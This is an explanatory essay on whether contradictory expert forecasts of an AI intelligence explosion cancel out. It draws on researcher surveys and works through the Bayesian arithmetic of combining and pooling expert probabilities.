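# Do opposite expert predictions about an intelligence explosion cancel out?

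## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. Some researchers expect one within a few years, while others of similar standing don't expect one. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects the explosion in 2027, while a sceptic complains that the newest report on the subject "is missing too much".

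Suppose someone who follows science news but has no training in the field hears one researcher call a very fast rise in AI capability likely and another, equally credentialed, call it close to impossible. Their qualifications do not help her choose between them. Their arguments help less than she might hope, because any argument that persuades her has already failed to persuade someone who knows far more than she does. One of the researchers presumably believes something silly, but she cannot tell which. Whether she can say that the two forecasts cancel and stop thinking about the question depends on what she means by "cancel" and on what exactly the researchers disagree about.

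### Explosion and takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

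The argument gives a direction of change but not how fast it would happen. It also starts from a machine that beats people at everything, while present-day versions require only AI that can do the work of AI researchers. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes an explosion in which years of AI progress would take months or less. In GovAI's account, the speedup would come largely from adding researchers. Only some thousands of people now do research at the frontier of AI. Software that could do their job would run in many copies at once, which might amount to millions of extra researchers, and each better generation of systems would enlarge that workforce again. The two sides disagree in large part about how much faster discoveries would come with so many more researchers.

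Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People call a takeoff fast if it takes months or a year or two and slow if it takes decades, but there is no agreed line between the two. The debate over which to expect goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it at length. Takeoff is distinct from an intelligence explosion, which is a possible cause of a fast takeoff and the usual reason for expecting one.

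### Credence, prior and odds

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Her prior is her credence before she received some piece of evidence, which in this case is what the two researchers told her.

Odds express a probability as the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A credence of 10% is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or odds of 1 to 9. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. The multiplier, called the Bayes factor, is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a Bayes factor of nine moves someone from 10% to 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength moves them to 90%, and a third moves them to odds of 81 to 1, a little under 99%. Equally strong pieces of evidence can therefore change a percentage by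 different amounts, which matters when two experts' opposite predictions are said to be equally strong.

### Four things "cancel" can mean

In this example, the outsider starts with a prior of 20% that takeoff will be fast, which is odds of 1 to 4. The more alarmed researcher tells her the probability is 90%, and the sceptic tells her it is 10%.

She may mean that the two experts' predictions together leave her prior unchanged. Each prediction is evidence, but she gives the second a Bayes factor that is the inverse of the first's, so the two multiply to 1 and her probability stays at 20%.

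She may instead mean that her estimate should be halfway between theirs. That gives 50%, whatever her prior was. This rule is easy to confuse with leaving the prior alone, because the two give the same answer for anyone whose prior was 50%, and people tend to choose 50% when they have no idea. For our outsider, the two answers differ by thirty percentage points.

A third listener would ignore both researchers and treat the risk as zero. Hardly anyone would state this as a rule, but a committee might do it in practice by hearing two witnesses contradict each other and moving to the next item. Discarding both testimonies, however, would only return the outsider to 20%, her estimate before anyone spoke. To get from there to zero, she needs another premise, such as that a danger doesn't count until experts agree on it.

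"Cancel" can also be a claim about value, not about how likely a fast takeoff is. Someone might think a fast takeoff is as likely to end disease and poverty as to end in disaster, and that the gain would be as large as the loss. She will say that the benefits offset the harms, whether she gives a fast takeoff a probability of 5% or 95%.

These readings lead to different decisions. Suppose a government can buy an emergency plan for $1 billion that would save $3 billion if takeoff is fast and nothing otherwise. If its credence in a fast takeoff is 50%, the expected saving is $1.5 billion and it should buy the plan. At 20%, the expected saving is $0.6 billion and it should decline, though it should still buy a plan that did the same job for $100 million. At zero, it should refuse even the cheaper plan. Believing that a fast takeoff's benefits would offset its harms gives an official no reason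 to refuse the plan, because reducing the harms without reducing the benefits is valuable whatever the takeoff's net effect. That belief would instead make her indifferent to whether the takeoff happens.

### Three claims to keep apart

The researchers' disagreement needs the same care, because three separate claims are often made together: that takeoff will be fast, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and that advanced AI will arrive soon. None of these entails another. A person can expect human-level AI by 2030 followed by thirty years of gradual improvement, or expect it in 2070 followed by a takeoff lasting a few months. They can also expect a fast takeoff that ends well.

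Real experts combine the claims in these ways. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies. Someone who heard only the disagreement about growth would not know how many of them shared the concern about risk.

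Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, seem to combine early AI timelines with low estimates of extinction risk. In the spring 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, summarises a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues in which superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The comparison is loose because the panels differ and the studies are four years apart, but it would still be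 a mistake to infer how much a forecaster fears AI from how soon she expects it.

### How widely opinion is spread

The best evidence on what AI researchers in general think of the explosion argument comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts wrote to everyone with a findable address who had published at six leading venues the year before. The invitation reached about 18,500 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. The question about the explosion argument went to a random subset, and 299 people answered it. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents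 said how likely they thought the argument was to be "broadly correct". AI Impacts had also asked about the argument in a 2016 survey with 352 respondents, and the answers are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
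| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Apart from a thin top band, the shares of researchers in the five bands are not far from the 20% each that an even split would give. Their answers form a continuous spread rather than two separate camps, so an outsider who hears one researcher say 90% and another say 10% has heard from its two ends. In 2023 the median answer was "about even", with about 69 people at the sceptical end and about 27 at the confident end.

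The question's wording also affects what the answers mean. It begins with an "if" and its conclusion says "could", so a respondent who thinks that AI will never do nearly all research might still call the argument correct, and so might one who thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible but not very likely. The question is also about general technological progress, while GovAI's definition is about AI progress. AI Impacts gave other respondents versions with time limits and told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median chance of a dramatic rise in the rate of technological improvement, by a factor of ten for instance, was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. The medians for machines vastly better than people at all professions were 10% and 60% over the same periods.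 Most of these researchers expected something dramatic eventually, and their doubts were about speed. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence.

Between 2016 and 2023, surveyed researchers as a group came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, but their views on how fast things would go afterwards hardly changed. The year by which their combined forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047. In both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 29% of respondents gave the explosion argument a more than 60% chance of being correct.

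Even the forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some participants about machines that can do every task, and others about machines that can do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, although the two events sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. The two groups were randomly chosen from the same profession, so some of the disagreement between any two experts in the news may also come from the questions reporters asked them.

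The spread in predictions about catastrophe lies largely within individual people's forecasts. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Treating the two groups as cancelling out therefore discards what many in both groups agree on, which is that the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad.

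Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was skewed towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This addresses the concern that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it is a weaker answer to the concern that worried people are more likely to fill in a survey about AI. Grace and colleagues checked who replied and found that most groups responded at similar rates, though authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee.

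There may also be a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the team thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the team finds names. Company researchers were the less sceptical group in the interviews by Field and colleagues, so having too few of them would make the profession look more doubtful of an explosion than it is.

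Portfolio reports the fourth edition's results on timing and catastrophe but none on the explosion argument. The date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved again, to 2042. The median chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% on the general form of the question. These answers were more than eighteen months old when published, and the technology had changed a great deal in that time.

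The only more recent survey is a small poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% of them thought that AI capable of recursive self-improvement with little human involvement already exists. Another 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to twenty-five years, and 3% thought it would never exist. The percentages are rough because so few people responded, but they add a complication missing from the older surveys, because researchers now disagree about whether the process has begun.

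## The case that opposite predictions cancel

An outsider can learn from an expert's prediction the way she learns from a smoke alarm. An alarm goes off more often when there is a fire than when there isn't, so hearing one should raise her probability of a fire. Similarly, if a researcher is more likely to predict a fast takeoff when one is coming than when one isn't, his prediction is evidence for a fast takeoff, with a Bayes factor above 1, even if she doesn't follow his reasoning.

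Suppose our outsider gives the alarmed researcher's prediction a Bayes factor of 9, which raises her probability from 20% to about 69%. If the sceptic is equally reliable and reached his view separately, his prediction of a slow takeoff has a Bayes factor of 1/9, and she returns to her prior of 20%. The predictions cancel in either order and for any Bayes factor k, because k times 1/k is 1.

Cancelling in this sense lets her take both researchers seriously without deciding which of them is right, and it works for crowds as well as pairs. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, consider independent, equally reliable people who divide over a yes-or-no question. Each person on one side offsets one on the other, so only the surplus counts. If each person is right 80% of the time, a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 is as strong as a unanimous vote of ten,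 because each of the thousand opposed pairs multiplies the odds by 1. Many people find this hard to believe. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, give the algebra behind it. Any opinion that rules nothing out has an inverse, and multiplying both into her own opinion leaves it unchanged.

### Why 90% and 10% are rarely opposites

So far the experts have been reporting Bayes factors, but real experts report credences, which mix their evidence with what they believed beforehand. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the difference with Southern California, where they suppose it is sunny 80% of the time. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday has told the locals nothing new. If a second forecaster also says 80%, multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 counts the climate twice and gives 16 to 1, or 94%, although neither forecaster had any news about Saturday.

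The remedy is to divide the prior out. Let O be the odds of a fast takeoff that the listener and both experts started from, and let A and B be the two experts' odds now. The first expert's evidence moved him from O to A, so it had a Bayes factor of A/O. The second expert's evidence had a Bayes factor of B/O. The listener has only the prior, and she multiplies it by both:

combined odds = O × (A/O) × (B/O) = (A × B) / O

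Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this is the right answer when the two experts' evidence is independent, given the truth about the question.

For experts who say 90% and 10%, A is 9 and B is 1/9. Their product is 1, so the combined odds are 1/O, and the listener's new probability is 100% minus her old one. A rule that averaged the experts' probabilities would give 50% in every row of this table.

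| Shared prior | Bayes factor of "90%" | Bayes factor of "10%" | Combined estimate | True opposite of "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 1/9 | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 36 | 4/9 | 80% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 81 | 1 | 90% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 891 | 11 | 99% | 0.001% |

The two forecasts cancel only in the top row. If the experts share a prior of 10%, the sceptic who says 10% has found no evidence either way, so nothing offsets the alarmed expert's evidence. If their prior is 1%, the sceptic has raised his estimate tenfold, so both experts have found evidence for a fast takeoff and differ only in how much.

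The last column gives the forecast that would offset a 90%. With a prior of 10%, the first expert's evidence multiplied his odds by 81, so the second expert's evidence must divide them by 81. That takes the odds from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 729, so a sceptic would have to put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 0.14%, or roughly one in 700, to offset a colleague who said 90%. Forecasts of 90% and 10% look like equal opposites because people measure them from 50%.

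### The assumptions behind the formula

Nobody should go from 1% to 99% on the strength of two interviews. The 99% in the bottom row depends on the assumption that both experts began at 1%. If they began at 50% and only the listener began at 1%, their forecasts have Bayes factors of 9 and 1/9, which cancel, and she stays at 1%. The same two forecasts can therefore leave her at 1% or at 99%, depending on the experts' starting probabilities, which neither expert stated.

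Pettigrew and Weisberg have a version for this case, in which the listener divides each expert's odds by that expert's own prior odds. They point out that people sometimes reveal their priors by saying what they used to think. A researcher quoted in a news story seldom does. Without the priors, even the direction of the evidence is unclear. If the alarmed researcher started at 80% and rose to 90%, while the sceptic started at 2% and rose to 10%, their evidence has Bayes factors of 2.25 and about 5.4, both in favour of a fast takeoff. Together, these would take our outsider from 20% to 75%, even though a newspaper reader who saw only the 90% and the 10% would think the two predictions cancelled out.

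Pettigrew and Weisberg have a reason for requiring a shared prior. The listener may grant that an expert who started from a different prior has more data than she does, but she has no reason to adopt his conclusion as it stands, because she would have drawn a different one from the same data.

The formula is also hard to apply to AI researchers because it describes people who gathered separate evidence, and researchers who disagree about takeoff have mostly read the same papers and used the same systems. Two people with the same prior and the same evidence who both reason correctly cannot disagree. So if the researchers' evidence is the same, either they started with different priors or at least one of them has made a mistake.

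A defender of cancellation can reply to this by citing Pettigrew and Weisberg, who suggest that a listener can sometimes treat a difference in priors as though it were data. One person's hunch that an event is likely may count as much as having seen it happen once, and another's hunch that it is unlikely as much as having seen it fail to happen once, so the two offset each other like one head and one tail. But Pettigrew and Weisberg add that the analogy needn't hold, and that a listener may reasonably think someone's prior isn't worth taking seriously. To use this reply, our outsider therefore has to judge how much insight lies behind each researcher's prior, and cancellation was appealing because it spared her such judgments.

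The independence condition is also stricter than it sounds. Pettigrew and Weisberg's main example is a coin of unknown bias. Once the bias is fixed, one person's tosses carry no information about another's, so multiplying their odds works for estimating the bias, but not for predicting whether the next toss will land heads. Suppose two people each see 15 heads in 20 tosses and so give heads a 73% chance on the next toss. Multiplying their odds gives 88%, while pooling their tosses, 30 heads in 40, gives 74%. The multiplied figure is too high because both sets of tosses are evidence about the bias, which only partly determines the next toss. The speed of takeoff may well be like the next toss. Both researchers' evidence bears on some underlying fact, such as how much adding researchers speeds up discovery, but takeoff speed also depends on much else.

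An ideal listener could handle all of this by working out in advance how likely each possible pair of reports would be if takeoff were fast and if it were slow, but no real listener has those numbers. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that someone with two propositions to consider and two advisers who report in steps of ten percentage points would need opinions about more than 300,000 possibilities. They offer multiplication as a shortcut but say it won't give reasonable results in every case. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, goes further and argues that policymakers whose experts disagree need more than a Bayesian method that treats expert testimony as evidence.

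### Equally reliable experts who still don't balance

Opposite predictions cancel only if they are equally strong evidence, which matching credentials, or even identical abilities, don't guarantee. Suppose two experts would each predict a fast takeoff 60% of the time if one were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't. A prediction of "fast" then has a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of a fast takeoff. A prediction of "slow" has a Bayes factor of 4/9, because each expert would make it 40% of the time if a fast takeoff were coming and 90% of the time if it weren't. If one expert says "fast" and the other says "slow", the combined Bayes factor is about 2.7, which raises our outsider's probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 40%.

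The imbalance arises because this kind of expert is cautious about dramatic predictions, so a dramatic prediction from him is stronger evidence than an undramatic one. In a field where journalists and investors reward bold forecasts, researchers may predict an explosion on thin evidence, which would make the sceptic's statement more informative. Opposite predictions cancel only if errors in each direction are equally common, and an outsider rarely knows whether they are.

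### Experts who share a source

Suppose three researchers predict a fast takeoff and one predicts a slow one, and each prediction on its own has a strength of k = 3. If all four are independent, the three fast predictions multiply the odds by 27 and the slow one divides them by 3. The odds rise ninefold, and our outsider goes from 20% to 69%. If the three are repeating one influential report, they count as a single prediction, which multiplies the odds by 3. The slow prediction cancels it, and she stays at 20%.

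Most real cases lie in between. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that five people whose opinions partly overlap might count as three independent ones, so a listener can give each of them three-fifths of the usual weight. If our three researchers count as two, the odds rise threefold and the outsider ends at 43%. Her answer can be anything from 20% to 69%, depending on how much the three researchers have relied on one another's work.

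Philosophers disagree about how severe the discount should be. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticises the idea that a novice should go by the numbers when experts disagree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he denies Goldman's principle that experts who aren't independent add nothing to the count. For example, a researcher might check a colleague's forecast and catch some of the mistakes, so that she endorses it 90% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. She is following him, but her endorsement still has a Bayes factor of 1.5, so it adds some evidence that the forecast is right.

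Discussion between experts creates a similar problem. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people who each start at 60% hear each other's views and both move to 69%. They then meet a third person, who is at 80%. If she multiplies both of their new odds into hers, she arrives at 95%, but the evidence the three of them hold supports only 90%. She has counted the pair's evidence twice, because each one's new odds already include the other's. Researchers on opposite sides of the takeoff dispute have been hearing each other for a long time. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book-length exchange between two of them, and each has held his views since then knowing the other's case.

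Dependence matters most when the number of experts is large. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the sceptical end outnumbered the confident end by about 42 people. If each of them gets a Bayes factor of just 1.1, barely better than a guess, and we treat them as independent, the surplus divides the odds by about 55. Our outsider then falls from 20% to less than half of one percent. Getting such a confident answer from such weak opinions suggests that the result comes almost entirely from the independence assumption. People in one profession, who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, supply far fewer than 42 separate pieces of evidence.

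### When a reporter picks the extremes

Outsiders usually hear from experts whom someone else has chosen. Suppose a reporter can call a hundred researchers, each of whom has a 30% chance of confidently predicting an explosion if one is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. A confident prediction from a researcher picked at random has a Bayes factor of 3. But a reporter who wants a confident believer will keep calling until she finds one. If the researchers answer independently, she will almost certainly find one whether or not an explosion is coming, so finding one has a Bayes factor of only 1.00003.

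The same goes for the sceptic the reporter finds to balance the story. Both quotations have Bayes factors of almost exactly 1, so readers should keep their priors. Here the opposite predictions do cancel, even if the two experts differ in reliability, because the reporter's search removed whatever evidence their forecasts contained. Readers would learn more from how many calls the reporter made to get each quotation.

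This defence covers only forecasts that reach the public because they are extreme. It doesn't apply to a survey that invites every researcher in a field, or to an expert the outsider picked before knowing his view.

### The expert who is reliably wrong

Some people distrust a forecaster so much that they treat his prediction as evidence for the opposite. For example, when a researcher who has repeatedly announced revolutions predicts an intelligence explosion, they conclude that there probably won't be one.

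Suppose a forecaster says "fast" with probability a if takeoff will be fast and with probability b if it will be slow. The Bayes factor of his saying "fast" is a/b. His forecast is evidence for a slow takeoff only if a is smaller than b, meaning he is less likely to predict a fast takeoff when one is coming than when it isn't. A forecaster who says "fast" about everything has a and b both equal to 1. If most technologies develop slowly, he will be wrong most of the time, but his forecast has a Bayes factor of 1, so it gives the listener no reason to change their estimate.

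A forecaster can even be wrong nearly every time and still be worth listening to. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 technologies take off fast, and the forecaster predicts a fast takeoff for 45 of those 50 and for 570 of the other 950. He is wrong about 570 of his 615 predictions of a fast takeoff, or 93%. But a technology has a 7.3% chance of taking off fast if he predicts it will, compared with 5% if he hasn't commented on it. His prediction has a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of what he predicts. His record looks bad because fast takeoffs are rare in this example and he predicts too many of them, but neither fact makes a smaller than b.

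Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in a 2007 post, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence". A LessWrong post, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, quotes him as saying that large numbers of embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but that this is evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Such cults would then be rarer if aliens existed, which is the condition that a be smaller than b. LessWrong's summary, *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, adds that random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time. Anyone who is reliably wrong on a balanced set of such questions must therefore be tracking the truth somehow, and bad reasoning alone won't achieve that.

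In principle, a person's confidence in a claim can be evidence against it. Easwaran and colleagues call such a person an anti-expert and suggest political pundits and film critics as examples. For predictions about takeoff, this would require a mechanism like Yudkowsky's aliens. For instance, if companies close to an explosion made their staff keep quiet, public predictions of one might become rarer as it approached. A listener who suspects such a mechanism should say so and defend the claim, because a poor track record isn't enough to establish it.

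Our outsider cannot dismiss the alarmed researcher as a crank and still use his forecast to cancel the sceptic's. If he were a true anti-expert, his forecast would reinforce the sceptic's. If he is merely unreliable, his forecast has a Bayes factor near 1 and offsets almost nothing, so a sceptic's forecast with a factor of 1/9 would lower the outsider's probability from 20% to under 3%.

### Where the prior comes from

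Suppose that every condition holds and the forecasts cancel exactly. A listener with a prior of 2% and another with a prior of 60% will both keep those estimates after hearing the same two experts. They may disagree about whether to prepare for a fast takeoff as sharply as the experts did, with the dispute now resting on their priors instead of the forecasts.

If the outsider has no idea whether takeoff will be fast or slow and gives every option the same probability, her prior depends on how she lists the options. With only "fast" and "slow" on the list, each gets 50%. If she divides fast takeoffs into those that last months and those that last a year or two, the chance of a fast takeoff rises to two-thirds, and if she divides the slow ones instead, it falls to one-third. Easwaran and colleagues show how to adjust the calculation so that subdividing an option doesn't raise its share, but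 they offer no solution to the problem of which list to start from.

She could reasonably take her prior from a survey. Her 20% matches the 2023 AI Impacts median for a dramatic speed-up within two years of high-level machine intelligence. But a survey median is itself expert testimony. If her two researchers were among the respondents, or got their views from people who were, she has already counted their views. And if she thinks expert opinions on takeoff cancel out, she has little basis for taking her prior from them.

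The outsider could also base a prior on history. Most new technologies spread over decades, so someone who regards AI as one more technology will start with a low prior. Someone who groups it with farming and industry, the few changes after which economies grew many times faster, will start with a higher one, though those changes took far longer than a year or two. Both comparisons are defensible. To choose between them, the outsider has to decide whether software that does research is more like a better tool or a larger population of researchers, which the experts were already arguing about.

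## The case for averaging the experts

If an outsider lets the two forecasts cancel, she returns to her prior, which she has little basis for. Averaging the experts' probabilities avoids this problem because it doesn't use her prior. The justification is that both researchers know everything she knows about AI and much more, so their forecasts should already reflect any information behind her prior.

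### Equal say for equally good judges

Philosophers developed the argument for averaging by considering epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In 2007, Adam Elga and David Christensen each defended the equal weight view, according to which someone who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each friend's only reason to favour her own answer is that it is hers, so both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

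Elga argued that the alternative to averaging has an absurd result. Suppose someone gives her own view a little extra weight whenever she and a peer disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will think she was probably right more often than the peer, and so is the better judge. But she hasn't checked any of the answers, so she has no grounds for that conclusion.

An outsider's case is simpler because she has no forecast of her own to favour. If she has no reason to think one researcher more reliable than the other, leaning towards either would be arbitrary.

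Similar credentials don't make two people peers, however. For Elga, they are peers only if the person judging them would have thought them equally likely to be right before hearing their answers, setting aside the reasoning in dispute. He thought opponents over abortion rarely meet this condition, because they also disagree about many related questions, so each has reason to doubt the other's judgment. Researchers who disagree about takeoff may be in the same position, since many of them also disagree about how intelligence works and what drives economic growth. An outsider with no opinion on those related questions can't use them to decide which researcher to trust more, so equal weight may be right for her even if it isn't right for the researchers.

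Averaging also gives a different answer from multiplying the evidence when the experts agree. Suppose the outsider's prior is 1% and both researchers say 10%. The average is 10%. But if both researchers also started at 1% and reached 10% through separate evidence, each found evidence with a Bayes factor of 11, and combining it gives 55%. An average always falls within the range of the forecasts. That is sensible if the experts are drawing on the same evidence, but it wastes information if their evidence differs.

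### Two ways to take the average

Pooling means turning several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. Arithmetic pooling takes the ordinary average of two probabilities p and q:

pooled probability = (p + q) / 2

Geometric pooling works with the experts' odds, A and B. It multiplies them and takes the square root:

pooled odds = √(A × B)

With n experts, arithmetic pooling adds their probabilities and divides by n. Geometric pooling multiplies their odds and takes the nth root. Dividing these pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds gives a probability. Either rule can give some experts more weight than others.

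| The two forecasts | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% and 30% | 45% | 44.5% |
| 90% and 0.12% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.54% |
| 20% and 0% | 10% | 0% |

Arithmetic and geometric pooling always agree on forecasts that mirror each other around 50%, because the odds of such a pair multiply to 1. Someone who hears only 90% and 10% gets 50% either way, so she won't notice that she has to choose between the rules. The choice matters for 20% and 0.12%, the median forecasts of two groups that disagreed about existential catastrophe from AI. For these, arithmetic pooling gives a risk about six times as high as geometric pooling.

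The results differ because the arithmetic pool depends on differences in percentage points, while the geometric pool depends on ratios of odds. Lowering one forecast from 0.12% to 0.012% hardly changes the arithmetic pool, but it cuts that forecast's odds by a factor of ten and reduces the geometric pool to about a third of what it was.

### The dispute over geometric pooling

Forecasters who recommend geometric pooling as a default point first to its track record. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and geometric pooling was more accurate than the arithmetic average or the median. In a larger test, on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, geometric pooling had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for arithmetic pooling. The Brier score is the average squared difference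 between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

The advantage is real but small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Metaculus scores to 0.116 for geometric pooling and 0.122 for arithmetic pooling, a bigger gain than switching rules. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, groups of four answered general-knowledge questions and the rules did about equally well, but the answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom differ much. All of these tests used questions with known answers, and most of the Metaculus questions drew dozens of forecasters, so the tests are weaker evidence about how to combine two researchers' forecasts of something that has never happened.

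The second argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same probability whether forecasts are pooled before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose one researcher gives a fast takeoff 50% and another gives it 10%, and then both see a result that they agree has a Bayes factor of 9 in favor of a fast takeoff. They move to 90% and 50%. Pooling geometrically before the result gives 25%, which the result raises to 75%, and pooling afterwards also gives 75%. With arithmetic pooling, the order matters. Pooling first gives 30%, which the result raises to 79%, while pooling afterwards gives 70%. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) lists this property among the known advantages of the geometric rule.

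Supporters of geometric pooling also value its sensitivity to an expert with special knowledge. Suppose one person puts the chance of an event at 10% and an insider puts it at 1 in 1,000. Arithmetic pooling gives about 5%, and would still give about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 10,000. Geometric pooling gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen replies that geometric pooling can produce numbers that aren't probabilities. In his example, exactly one of three events A, B and C must happen, and three experts each favour a different one.

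| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Arithmetic pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Geometric pool | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% |

The odds on A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and the cube root of their product is about 0.48, which is a probability of 32.5%. B and C also get 32.5% each, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5%, even though one of the three is certain to happen. The rule also gives "A or B" a probability of 67.5%, but the separate probabilities of A and B add up to only 65%.

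The obvious fix is to scale up the three numbers to add up to 100%. Mennen objects that the answer then depends on which other questions someone asked. A listener who asks the experts only about A gets 32.5%, and one who also asks about B and C gets 33.3%. The first listener could predict this rise before asking about B or C, but nobody should expect new information to move their estimate in a particular direction.

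The problem carries over to takeoff. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* defines the rule only relative to a particular list of possibilities. For each item, the rule multiplies the two experts' probabilities and takes the square root, then scales the results up to total 100%. With only two items, this gives the same answer as pooling the odds. Suppose the list has three items: a takeoff lasting months, one lasting a year or two, and a slow one. One expert gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. If the first two items both count as fast, each expert gives a fast takeoff a 90% chance. Geometric pooling over all three items gives it 85%, because the rule lowers the probability of the two items on which the experts disagree. If the list has only "fast" and "slow", geometric pooling gives 90%. Arithmetic pooling gives 90% with either list.

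Mennen also questions whether an extreme forecast shows that the expert has special knowledge. For example, two experts might predict the next twenty flips of a coin. The first gives every sequence the same chance, roughly one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Although 10% looks more moderate, the second expert is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Similarly, if fast takeoffs are very unlikely on general grounds, a forecast of 20% needs stronger evidence than a forecast of 0.12%.

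Unreliable forecasters can distort the result under both rules. In a panel of ten, one person can't move the arithmetic average by more than ten percentage points, but under geometric pooling a single absurdly low forecast can pull the result arbitrarily close to zero, and a forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero. Under arithmetic pooling, a single absurdly high forecast can greatly inflate a small probability. A commenter on Mennen's post imagined asking ten people for the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

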